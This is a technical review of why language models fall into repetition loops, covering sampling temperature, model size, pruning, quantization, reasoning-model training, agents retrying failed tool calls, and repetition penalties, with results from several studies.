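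Another experiment used top-nσ sampling, which keeps tokens whose logits are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest logit. Temperature doesn't change which tokens it keeps. At temperature 2, the text stayed coherent for longer, but 71% of the long texts still ended in a loop.

Forcing top-nσ to keep at least two tokens removes every lock. At temperature 1 this made almost no difference, because a second token with a probability of one in a million is almost never sampled. At temperature 2, it reduced the looping rate from 75% to 2% in a test on eight models, while the quality score stayed about the same, at 3.3 out of 10.

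The same change harmed coding agents, which have to type exact commands. At temperature 2, the number of malformed commands rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per task. A near-certain token in a command is usually correct, but the sampler cannot distinguish it from a near-certain token in a loop. Repetition penalties are meant to make that distinction based on the earlier text.

People who use hosted models may not be able to change these settings. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, for a model released in July 2026, says the service ignores custom values for temperature, top-p and top-k. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove the three parameters from their requests.

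## Do larger models repeat less?

Larger models usually loop less, so users who can't change the sampling settings can often switch to a larger model instead. The difference can be large when two models run with the same settings, though differences in training often matter as much as size. It is small when the models produce text with the same average surprisal.

### At the same surprisal

Basu and colleagues compared GPT-2 models of different sizes at the same cross-entropy rate, using top-p sampling. GPT-2 XL, which has 1,558 million parameters, repeated only slightly less than the model with 117 million. The paper plots the difference but doesn't give a number for it.

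Even this small advantage is hard to attribute to size, because each model's surprisal is calculated from its own probabilities. A larger model predicts text better, so its pure samples probably average fewer bits of surprisal per token. To reach 3 bits per token, it needs a higher p than the small model, and the wider sampling may itself reduce repetition.

In most experiments, larger models repeat less than smaller ones at the same settings. If repetition depended only on surprisal, they would repeat more, because the reasoning above suggests that a larger model's text will be more predictable at a fixed p.

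### From repeated answers to invented ones

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to complete lists that had more places than correct answers. One prompt begins "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", which leaves 20 places to fill after the five real colours. The main test had 95 such questions, none with more than 15 correct answers, and used greedy decoding. The researchers labelled each answer as correct, invented or repeated. A wrong answer counted as invented the first time it appeared and as repeated after that.

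The test used the Pythia models, which come in eight sizes and were all trained on the same data in the same way. Larger models gave more correct answers and fewer repeated ones, but also more invented ones. When the prompt no longer asked for 25 items, the average number of repeated answers still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as model size increased, while invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Another test asked about people who don't exist, such as a fictitious manga artist. Invented answers made up about 15% of the total in models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% in larger ones.

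Less repetition is not always an improvement, because a model can replace repeated items with invented ones, which are harder to notice. Anyone can see that a list contains "blue" four times, but a reader needs some knowledge of manga to notice that the named artist never drew a listed title. Raising the temperature also made Pythia-12B repeat less, but it invented more and gave fewer correct answers.

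Larger models also seem to delay repetition more than prevent it. Within a single list, Pythia-12B almost always gave correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats. The other models followed the same order. A larger model can produce more correct answers and more plausible invented ones, but it will run out of both if the list is long enough. Gemma's list of constellations ended in much the same way, with a long run of "Volans".

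These counts don't measure how often models loop, because a repeated answer doesn't have to come directly after its first occurrence. A model that returned to "blue" every few lines would score badly without being in a loop.

### Looping rates on contest problems

Pipis and colleagues counted loops directly in nine open-weight reasoning models. They gave the models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response and no repetition penalty. They usually count a response as looping if some 30-gram occurs at least 20 times. The table gives the share of responses under greedy decoding that met this threshold, and the share that met a stricter threshold of 60 times.

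| Model | At least 20 times | At least 60 times |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 41% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% |

Among the three R1-Distill-Qwen models, which were all trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, the larger models loop less. OpenThinker3-7B also loops less than OpenThinker3-1.5B. QwQ-32B loops least of all, but it differs from the OpenThinker3 models in training as well as size, since they were trained on its outputs.

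The researchers generated 20 responses to each problem, but greedy decoding produces few distinct responses to the same prompt, so the effective sample is closer to 60 than to 1,200. The gap between 76% and 37% is still very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between OpenThinker3-7B and QwQ-32B is only about four problems. Smaller models also looped more on 198 science questions from GPQA, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to these contests.

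Models also loop more on harder problems. For each model, Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems in each contest by the model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8 and compared the five easiest with the five hardest. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hard problems and 13% of responses to the easy ones.

The same contest is easier for a 32-billion-parameter model than for one with 1.5 billion, and that alone could explain why the larger model loops less. Researchers could separate the effect of size from that of difficulty by giving larger models harder problems, so that all the models have the same accuracy. Pipis and colleagues suspect that a model of any size may loop if the problems are hard enough.

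The two Phi-4 reasoning models are an exception because they looped more on easy problems. Their responses often reach the answer and then repeat sentences about presenting it in plain text, and they reach the answer more often when the problem is easy.

### Size or training?

Model size predicts little about how often models from different families loop. The models in the table with 7 or 8 billion parameters have looping rates from 10% to 54%. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops less than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which has about 21 times as many parameters.

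Models of the same size can loop at very different rates depending on how they were trained. Phi-4, an ordinary chat model, barely loops on the AIME problems, while the reasoning model built from it loops in 43% of its responses. Some chat models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, do loop, but less than the corresponding reasoning models. A further round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, had little effect. It is the main difference between Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which loop at almost the same rate.

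Longer training also reduces repetition. Ivgi and colleagues tested copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in its training. After 2 to 4 billion tokens of text, the model mostly repeated answers. Later copies repeated less and gave more correct and more invented answers, which is also how larger models differ from smaller ones. Many comparisons between a small old model and a large new one mix the effects of size and training, because developers usually train newer models on far more text. Comparing Pythia models of different sizes avoids this problem, so it gives better evidence that size itself reduces repetition.

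Instruction tuning has a similar effect. In the Pythia, OLMo and Llama families, the tuned models repeated fewer answers on average and invented more than the base models. The tuned Llama 3 70B gave fewer answers of every kind, because it often ended the list early or changed the subject. A low repetition count can therefore mean that a model stopped before it began to repeat itself. That helps the user, but the model might still have repeated itself if it had continued. Tuning also doesn't remove every type of loop. *Circular Reasoning* reports loops of digits in both base and instruction-tuned models.

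Model size also made little difference in two other tests. In Vera Zúñiga's test of single-token loops, the gap between the Pythia and GPT-Neo families persisted across sizes. In Chen and Wang's test of structured output, Qwen3-8B looped slightly more often than Qwen3-4B, which is half its size.

### Pruned models

Developers also shrink models after training. Pruning removes parameters, either by removing parts of each layer (width pruning) or by deleting whole layers (depth pruning). Brief fine-tuning then restores some of the lost ability.

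*FOCUS & RePAIR* compares a Llama model before and after pruning. Each version continued Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens, and the paper counted the continuations in which one repeated segment took up a large share of the text.

| Decoding | Before pruning | After width pruning | After depth pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 5.9% | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| Greedy | 26.6% | 63.1% | 63.7% |

Both kinds of pruning more than doubled the looping rate. The paper's main experiments removed only a quarter of the model's width. Among the distilled Qwen models, doubling the rate on AIME took a 21-fold reduction in size. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that pruning causes loops mainly by damaging what the model has learned.

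The pruned models had also been fine-tuned on the Alpaca instructions, while the unpruned model apparently had not. This difference is unlikely to explain the increase, since Li and colleagues found that training Llama2-7B on Alpaca made it repeat itself much less.

Larger pruned models don't always loop less. After width pruning and ordinary fine-tuning, the looping rate in 100-token texts was 1.1% for Llama-2-13B, 7.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 6.7% for Qwen2.5-3B.

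According to the paper, perplexity and task accuracy can barely change after pruning while loops become much more common. Many accuracy tests only require a choice between short answers, so the model has no opportunity to loop. A pruned model that will be used to generate long outputs should therefore be tested on them.

### Quantized models

Quantization keeps all the parameters but stores each one with fewer bits, usually 4 instead of 16. At 2 or 3 bits, it can cause severe looping in small reasoning models.

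In *Right On Q*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) counted wrong answers in which a Qwen3 model kept repeating the same sentence, block of text or calculation. At full precision, the 1.7-billion-parameter model made no such errors on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its 2-bit versions, retrained with existing methods, made them on 11.4% to 54.0% of the problems. The 4-billion-parameter model at 3 bits had lower rates on AIME problems, from 6.7% to 11.1%, compared with a single such error at full precision.

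Their own method trains the quantized model on its own generated text, with the full-precision model supplying the correct probabilities. This reduced the rate on MATH-500 to 2.4%. The model had the same number of parameters and bits as before, so much of the looping came from how developers had adapted it to low precision.

Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison by size in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*. They quantized Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to 2 bits by the same method, without retraining, and ran both at a temperature of 0.6 with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The 32B model looped mostly on the harder tasks, while the 8B model looped on almost all of them. The paper plots the looping rates without listing them, but it lists how often each 2-bit model finished its reasoning.

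| Task | Qwen3-8B finished | Qwen3-32B finished |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 23.6% | 84.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.3% | 80.8% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 27.1% | 99.8% |
| Pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande) | 32.0% | 98.0% |
| Everyday physics (PIQA) | 53.1% | 99.7% |
| Easy school science (ARC-Easy) | 85.8% | 99.9% |

Across models and tasks, accuracy tended to fall more when loops increased more after quantization, though an unfinished response isn't always a loop.

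Before quantization, the two models were about equally accurate on the word problems, at 96.1% for the 8B model and 95.8% for the 32B. At 2 bits, the 8B model's accuracy fell to 52.7%, while the 32B model's fell only to 93.3%. Because the problems weren't noticeably harder for the smaller model at the start, difficulty can't explain this gap as easily as it can in the AIME results, and the larger model seems to have had more spare capacity.

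Tests with low token limits can miss this damage. When Alimaskina and colleagues ran the 2-bit Qwen3-32B on GPQA with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, its responses became much longer as the limit rose, but hardly more accurate. The 4,000-token limit alone would have cut off much of the repetition.

Quantization doesn't always cause loops. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) tested a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token. On 120 problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens, going from 4 bits to 2 bits added no loops. The paper attributes the loops in its compressed model to pruning, which removed 192 experts from every layer, and notes that the quantization result applies to a particular scale and method. Two models labelled "2-bit" can therefore loop at very different rates.

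### Larger models can hold a loop more firmly

A model that seldom enters a loop may still tend to stay in one once it starts. Yan and colleagues found stronger self-reinforcement in larger LLaMA models, and Chen and Wang's results for copied text suggest a similar pattern in the Gemma family. With top-p at 0.9, far more of the repeated spans ended up locked in Gemma-2-9B than in Gemma-2-2B.

However, the context contained up to 200 copies of those spans. When it contained only three, Gemma-2-9B nearly always left the loop under the same setting, while Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, usually stayed in it. Model size evidently doesn't predict well how a loop develops over its first few repetitions.

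In the AIME results, about 40% of the looping responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did not repeat any 30-gram as many as 60 times, compared with about 5% of those from the 1.5B model. The larger model might have escaped loops more often, but it might also have started looping later or repeated longer passages. A 600-token argument, for example, fits into 30,000 tokens only 50 times. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations, but they give no evidence that the larger model escaped loops less often.

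One model can enter loops less often than another but be more likely to stay in them. Suppose a small model enters a loop in 20% of its responses and has a 90% chance of continuing after each copy, while a large model enters one in 5% and has a 99% chance of continuing. Five copies later, 11.8% of the small model's responses are still looping, compared with 4.8% of the large model's. After 50 copies, the shares are 0.1% and 3.0%. The large model would therefore appear to loop less if a detector required five copies, but more if it required 50.

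A small change at the start of a loop can often prevent it. *FOCUS & RePAIR* replaced the first two tokens of each loop from the unpruned Llama model with other highly ranked candidates, then let the model continue. With greedy decoding, the looping rate fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. With top-p sampling, it fell from 5.9% to 0.7%, but part of that drop would have happened anyway, because a second random draw often avoids a loop. If a larger model chooses slightly better tokens at such points, it can loop much less, even if its loops are just as hard to leave.

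### Frontier models

None of these studies measured looping in a current frontier model, and the largest model with a looping rate in the AIME comparison has 32 billion parameters. The closest evidence is developers' advice to users. Most providers of reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, according to Pipis and colleagues, who cite the pages for QwQ-32B and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 as examples. This advice doesn't imply that loops are frequent, since QwQ-32B looped in only 4% of its greedy responses to the AIME problems.

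It does suggest that large models can still repeat themselves at low temperatures. Google gives a similar warning for Gemini 3, especially for difficult mathematics and reasoning. Most of the smaller open models looped more on this kind of task.

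## Why do reasoning models loop at low temperature?

With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B loops far more often on AIME problems than QwQ-32B, the larger model that generated its training data. Pipis and colleagues point out that a student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the gap suggests errors in what the student learned. They describe two ways such errors can cause loops and reproduce both in small transformers trained on an artificial task. These results are from the 2026 version of the paper, which corrects a training bug that affected the artificial task but not the tests on real models.

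### When the next step is hard to learn

At a given point in a proof, the teacher usually writes the next step but sometimes restates a known fact. Restating is easy to imitate because the fact is already in the context. The correct next step depends on the problem, and a weak student may not be able to tell which of several plausible steps fits.

To make this precise, suppose there are n equally common kinds of problem, each with its own correct step. The teacher takes that step with probability 1 − p and goes back with probability p. A student that can't tell the kinds apart must use the same probabilities for all of them. If q₀ is its probability of going back and q₁ to qₙ are its probabilities for the n steps, its average training loss is

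−p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + ... + log qₙ)

This is lowest when each probability equals the action's overall frequency in the training data. The student therefore goes back with probability p and takes each forward step with probability (1 − p)/n.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each forward step has probability 0.14 and going back has probability 0.3. When the student samples at temperature 1, it still moves forward 70% of the time, though often with the wrong step. Under greedy decoding it always goes back, because going back is more likely than any single forward step. It then reaches the same decision and goes back again. At p = 0.3, this happens whenever there are at least three indistinguishable forward steps.

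The artificial task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph. A start node leads to a root, and five branches lead from the root, each four steps long. One branch ends at the goal. The model receives a list of the graph's connections, with the nodes numbered at random, and writes a walk from the start to the goal. The training walks take a step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3.

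The only difficult step is at the root, where the model must work out which branch leads to the goal. Every other node has a single way forward, which the model can look up in the list. Earlier research had shown that ordinary next-token training fails to teach models to choose the right branch, even when the network is large enough to represent the solution.

A perfect learner would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding. The trained transformer, with about 85 million parameters, reached it in 5.48% of tests, although choosing a branch at random would succeed 20% of the time. Many of its walks went back and forth between the start and the root until they ran out of tokens. Sampling greatly reduced this looping, but accuracy rose only to about 20%. The training walks never left the correct branch, so the model had learned to return to the same branch after every reset, even if that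 branch was wrong.

Pipis and colleagues then added exploration to the training data. At the root, the new walks took the correct branch with probability 0.5, took a wrong branch with probability 0.2, and went back with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the model's accuracy was close to zero, but at temperature 1 it reached the goal in about 72% of tests. Its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, 2.74 times the perfect learner's average of 24.6.

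The formula helps explain the extra length. A model that can't distinguish the branches gives the correct one a probability of 0.14, compared with 0.5 for a perfect learner. If that probability is the same at every visit to the root, the model needs about seven visits on average to choose the correct branch, while a perfect learner needs two.

When the branches were only two steps long, the model learned to favour the correct one and hardly looped, even with greedy decoding. The root still had five branches, so looping depended on whether the model could tell the branches apart, not just on how many there were.

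### When the model repeats the same choice

Loops can also arise when the model has learned almost the right probabilities. In a second version of the task, the training walks choose a branch at random, follow it to the end, and return to the start if the goal isn't there. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model is off by around 0.05, and these errors matter mainly because they persist from one visit to the next.

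But the errors persist from one visit to the next. The model's top choice at the root was the same on 80% of consecutive visits and its second choice on 60%, whereas independent random rankings would agree only 20% of the time. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so its persistence can't come from the model copying a choice it has just made. Pipis and colleagues conclude that the model's imitation of its own earlier choices doesn't fully explain why the errors persist.

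Under greedy decoding, the model reached the goal in 44.43% of tests, about what it would achieve by trying two of the five branches. It visited its most-used branch 11.84 times per walk on average. With sampling, the average fell to about 2.1, and the model reached the goal in about 99% of tests.

A small change to the training data eliminated the greedy loops. After a walk had visited a branch, the researchers lowered that branch's probability by 0.1 on later visits and split the 0.1 evenly among the unvisited branches. After one visit, the used branch has a probability of 0.1 and the other four have 0.225 each. Even if the model's estimate of each probability is off by 0.05, the used branch is still the least likely. The model trained on these walks never revisited a branch under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

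The two problems can also combine. In a graph with ten branches, the teacher took the correct one half the time and split the rest equally among four wrong ones, giving each a probability of 0.125. Once the student has tried a wrong branch, it can recognise that branch from the context, but it can't tell the other nine apart. The best it can do is give the used branch 0.125 and split the remaining 0.875 equally among the other nine, or about 0.097 each. Greedy decoding therefore returns to the branch that has just failed. Accuracy was 15% with greedy decoding and 80% at temperature 1.

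All of these loops can occur without each repetition making the next more likely. In the hard-learning task with exploration, the probability of going back stayed roughly constant however long the loop lasted. Self-reinforcement appeared only when the researchers replaced one training walk in a thousand with an endless loop. The probability of going back then rose towards 1 in most walks.

### Is temperature only a stopgap?

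Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap when learning errors are large, because sampling breaks the loop without teaching the model the right step. The star-graph results support this. In the hard-learning task, the model's walks were still far too long at temperature 1. Sampling at that temperature did fix the problem in the task with small, persistent errors, where the walks averaged 29.56 tokens, close to the teacher's 29.92.

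Real models show a similar pattern. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely loop, but they still write longer responses than QwQ-32B. This evidence is weaker because a less capable model may need more tokens for other reasons.

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a company post from July 2026, reports a more direct test. The company retrained two small reasoning models to avoid the tokens that had started their loops. The looping rate on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of its own LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding.

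Before retraining, LFM2.5-2.6B scored better as the temperature rose and looping became less common. After retraining, both models scored best with nearly greedy sampling and did worse near temperature 1. Much of the apparent benefit of a high temperature evidently came from avoiding loops, at least in these two models.

The retrained models reached more correct answers, although Liquid AI says the retraining taught them no new mathematics. This is compatible with the idea that models loop because they haven't learned the next step. In the star graph, the student gives the forward steps a combined probability of 0.7. If it became less likely to go back, greedy decoding would pick one of the forward steps. A reasoning model that can recognise a wrong turn could then try a different step, so it can make progress without knowing the right one in advance.

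A stopgap can still help someone using an existing model a lot, as the gains in accuracy on the star graphs show. However, it uses extra tokens and, once loops are rare, may lower accuracy.

### Do real reasoning traces match the star graph?

Pipis and colleagues looked for the same mechanisms in two responses to contest problems in which OpenThinker3-1.5B looped. They cut each response off near a loop and had both OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there 50 times at each temperature. GPT-5 judged whether each continuation made progress, such as finding a key insight or correcting the mistake.

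| Where the continuation starts | Temperature | Student | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs, before the final loop | 0.7 | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| | 1.0 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Divisibility by 22, after the first contradiction | 0.7 | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| | 1.0 | 21 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Divisibility by 22, in the final loop | 0.7 | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| | 1.0 | 27 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

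The student's restatements in the letter problem resemble the star-graph model's returns to the start, and the student's recurring mistake in the divisibility problem resembles that model choosing the same wrong branch. Later in the divisibility problem, the student looks for sets of three digits that add up to 17. It finds all three sets, then keeps checking them instead of moving on.

QwQ-32B made progress more often in every row, as both mechanisms predict. But a much larger model would probably do better on these problems whatever caused the loops. A stronger test would check whether the student divides its probability among several plausible next steps while the probability of restating stays the same. The researchers didn't attempt this because real reasoning steps are hard to sort into distinct actions, and several causes may operate at once. Two responses from one model are also a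 small sample.

From the last starting point, QwQ-32B with greedy decoding got stuck in the same loop as the student in all five attempts, although it had escaped from the earlier contradiction every time. By the last starting point, its context contained thousands of words of the student's confused reasoning. A poor context can therefore make even the teacher loop, so a loop doesn't have to come from a gap between student and teacher.

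### Arguments that repeat in new words

*Circular Reasoning* examines loops in which the argument repeats before the wording does. Its test set, LoopBench, has 700 problems designed to provoke loops. Some require long calculations, such as square roots to hundreds of digits, and others involve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi or logical paradoxes. The instructions forbid skipping steps.

Sentence loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had them in 45% of its responses, while no base or instruction-tuned model exceeded 3%. Pipis and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because reasoning traces contain many restatements and fresh starts for a student model to imitate. The rate also varied widely among reasoning models. Qwen3-32B had sentence loops in 4% of responses, and two closed models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had them in 0.3% when thinking.

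The paper traces sentence loops to an impasse, where the model can't find a solution but doesn't stop. Just before a loop, words such as "But" and "Wait" become unusually frequent and receive more of the model's attention. The model then generates one correction after another, with different wording but much the same content. Once exact repetition begins, the copies fill the most recent part of the context, where the model already concentrates much of its attention.

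Its early-warning system predicted 64% to 76% of sentence loops, typically more than 1,300 tokens before the exact repetition. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of responses that never looped. Some of those responses may have contained circular reasoning that the model escaped before it became a verbatim loop.

Loops of digits seem to have a different cause. They were common in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models, and some persisted at temperature 1. A long decimal expansion can fill the recent context with a repeating pattern even when the calculation is correct. The star-graph explanation doesn't fit these loops well, because they don't depend on the model having learned to backtrack.

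Preventing a model from repeating itself exactly doesn't get it unstuck. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports that when the larger Gemma 4 models were edited to suppress loops and given more room to write, many failures turned into endless self-correction. In one response, the 31B model used thousands of tokens on the title of one television episode, at one point writing "I am looping". The paper notes that suppressing repetition can't supply a missing fact.

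### Does reinforcement learning make looping worse?

The comparison of the two Phi-4 reasoning models suggested that a little reinforcement learning hardly affects looping. Pipis and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning could still cause loops because it resembles training a model on the best of several of its own attempts. The model is then again learning from a source better than itself and may again fail to learn the hard steps.

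Two developers have published looping rates for successive stages of training. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six Arabic-focused models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, and Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* introduces a model small enough to run on a phone. Their prompts and settings differ, so rates can be compared only within each column.

| After this stage | Jais 3, average of six models | LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking |
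|---|---|---|
| Last stage before fine-tuning | 8.2% | 15.74% |
| Fine-tuning on example responses | 13.8% | 14.98% |
| Preference training against loops | 1.2% | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6% | 0.36% |

Fine-tuning on examples increased looping in all six Jais models, which fits the idea that imitating reasoning traces can cause loops. It made little difference to the LFM model, which had already been trained on such traces in the previous stage. The Jais models also looped more often at low temperatures. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model looped in 18.8% of responses at a temperature of 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6.

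Looping fell further during reinforcement learning in both cases, but both teams used rewards that discouraged it. Liquid AI penalised repeated n-grams early in this stage, and the Jais team penalised repetition in some of its tasks. Preference training had also removed most of the loops beforehand. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to bring loops back, but these results don't show whether it would without those measures.

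Reward design can also change the kind of looping that occurs. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on mathematics problems, using another model to grade its responses against a checklist. One version of the training combined the grades into a single reward for the whole response, and the other rewarded each step separately. The paper then tested 960 responses to AIME problems at a temperature of 0.7.

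| Model | Responses counted as looping | Self-correction phrases per response |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.8% | 0.9 |
| One reward for the whole response | 48.1% | 25.4 |
| Separate rewards for each step | 26.5% | 14.8 |

The paper defines looping broadly, counting any response with more than 20 self-correction phrases, repeated step headings or many duplicate paragraphs, so its rates aren't comparable with counts of exact loops. Before training, the model rarely corrected itself, so its loops must mostly have involved repeated headings or paragraphs. Training with a single reward slightly reduced the looping rate but made self-correction far more common. The paper suggests that separate rewards help a model move on from a finished step instead of returning to it.

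### Agents that repeat failed actions

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling software tools and reading the results. When a call fails, the controlling program usually adds the call and its error message to the context so the model can try something else.

Seeing a failed tool call in the context can make a small model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on simulated office tools. It compared the probability of a failing call with those of three alternatives, before and after the failure entered the context. The failing call's share of the probability across the four calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. With greedy decoding, the models produced exactly the failed call in 19% of cases after the failure entered the context, and in none before. This rate varied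 by model, from 43% in the smallest to zero in Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error with an acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from the call's text being in the context. The models could sometimes use an error message, but copying had a stronger effect. Instructing them not to repeat failed calls didn't help, but replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

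Deleting the failed call and starting again was the worst option, increasing exact repeats by a factor of 2.6. Doing so restores the context that led to the failure, and greedy decoding makes the same choice in the same context. The star-graph model has a similar problem when it returns to the root and takes the same branch.

Larger models repeat calls too. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The agents either chose one call at a time or planned all the calls first and revised the plan only after a failure. The table shows how often an agent made the same call with identical inputs at least twice.

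| Model | One call at a time | Whole plan first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 45.5% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.4% | 1.5% |

The two models with high rates are reasoning models, and the other two are ordinary instruction-tuned models. When the search tool returned only its top result and failed more often, Gemini's rate for one call at a time rose to 66.9%. Otani and colleagues suggest that writing a complete new plan makes an agent reconsider its approach instead of retrying the last step. But a single repeated call is much milder than an endless loop, and the experiment didn't vary temperature.

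Some agents repeat an action many times without detecting the repetition. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests agents from the point where they have taken the same action three times. Some continue without mentioning the repetition, while others change course, with or without acknowledging it.

The program that calls the model can also cause loops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) identifies 68 cases of potentially endless loops in agent software, all caused by the lack of a firm limit on repeated steps. In one, the program keeps requesting a plan from a model until it gets one it can read. If the first plan is unreadable, the prompt stays the same, and the model decodes greedily, every retry will return the same plan.

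## What do repetition penalties and retraining fix, and what do they cost?

Unlike temperature and truncation, a repetition penalty takes the earlier text into account. Before sampling, it lowers the logits of tokens that would repeat part of that text. The table shows five common penalties, where z is a token's logit, and a, b, n and the Greek letters are settings.

| Penalty | Tokens it affects | New logit |
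|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | any token already in the text | z / θ if z is positive, z × θ if z is negative |
| Presence | any token already in the text | z − α |
| Frequency | any token already in the text | z − α × number of earlier occurrences |
| n-gram blocking | any token that would complete an n-gram already in the text | minus infinity |
| DRY | any token that would extend a match of m tokens, if m is at least a | z − λ × b^(m − a) |

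Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat . the cat sat". Only the full stop would continue the loop. A presence penalty lowers all four distinct tokens by the same amount, and a frequency penalty lowers "the" twice as much as the full stop, because "the" has occurred twice. Blocking repeated 4-grams rules out only the full stop. DRY also affects only the full stop. The last three tokens match an earlier stretch, so with the usual settings (λ = 0.8, b = 1.75, a = 2) DRY subtracts 0.8 × 1.75, or 1.4, from the full stop's logit.

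### The multiplicative penalty

Salesforce introduced the multiplicative penalty in 2019 with its CTRL model, and most programs for running open models now offer it. Basu and colleagues used it to reduce GPT-2's repetition at a given surprisal, trying strengths from 1 to 20 with k = 3 and k = 6. The penalty's strength poorly predicted how much repetition remained. Repetition came close to zero only in texts with a high cross-entropy rate.

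The penalty formula may explain part of this. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training does not determine where a model's logits lie relative to zero, but the multiplicative penalty's effect depends on where they lie. If a repeated token has a logit of 4 and a new one has 3, a penalty strength of 1.3 lowers the repeated token's logit to 3.08, which is still higher than the new token's. Subtracting 10 from every logit changes these two to −6 and −7 without changing the probabilities. The penalty then lowers the repeated token's logit to −7.8, which is below the new token's.

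Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, found that the most probable token in the small GPT-2 had a median logit of −161. A penalty strength of 1.02 would lower such a logit by about 3, while a strength of 2 would lower it by 161 and effectively ban the token. Most of the values Basu and colleagues tried may therefore have been far too high to show a gradual effect. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 95% of the repeated tokens had positive logits, so the same setting has a different effect.

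In another test, Hollows ran five models twice with a repetition penalty of 1.3, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. Between 58% and 96% of the greedy tokens differed between the two runs. Most of these differences follow from a few early ones, since texts rarely converge again after they diverge. With a presence penalty instead, no tokens differed.

Repetition penalties do the clearest damage in structured output, where correct text has to reuse brackets, commas and quotation marks. On 200 real-world JSON formats, a penalty of 1.3 reduced the share of valid outputs from 97% to 23%. Many of the remaining valid outputs came from formats with almost no required fields. At 1.1, the default in the program Ollama, 95.5% were still valid.

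The damage grows quickly with the penalty strength θ, because dividing a positive logit z by θ lowers it by z × (1 − 1/θ), and even a small drop in a logit greatly reduces a token's odds. If a closing bracket has a logit of 20, a strength of 1.1 lowers it by 1.8, so the bracket becomes less likely than a new token only if it was previously less than about 6 times as likely. A strength of 1.3 lowers the logit by 4.6, so the bracket becomes less likely than the new token even if it was previously 90 times as likely.

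Hollows proposes applying the penalty to log-probabilities, which do not depend on the zero point. This raises each repeated token's probability to the power θ before rescaling. With this change, JSON validity at a strength of 1.3 returned to 97%, but partly because the modified penalty is weaker and hardly affects a near-certain token. If the loop token has a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely token has 0.005, the strength would have to exceed 527 for the second token to overtake the first. On four of seven models, no strength up to 10 reduced repetition as much as the original penalty did at 1.15.

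### Bounded and growing penalties

Chen and Wang divide penalties into those with a fixed maximum and those that keep growing as a loop continues. A presence penalty has a fixed maximum because it subtracts the same amount whether a token has appeared twice or two hundred times.

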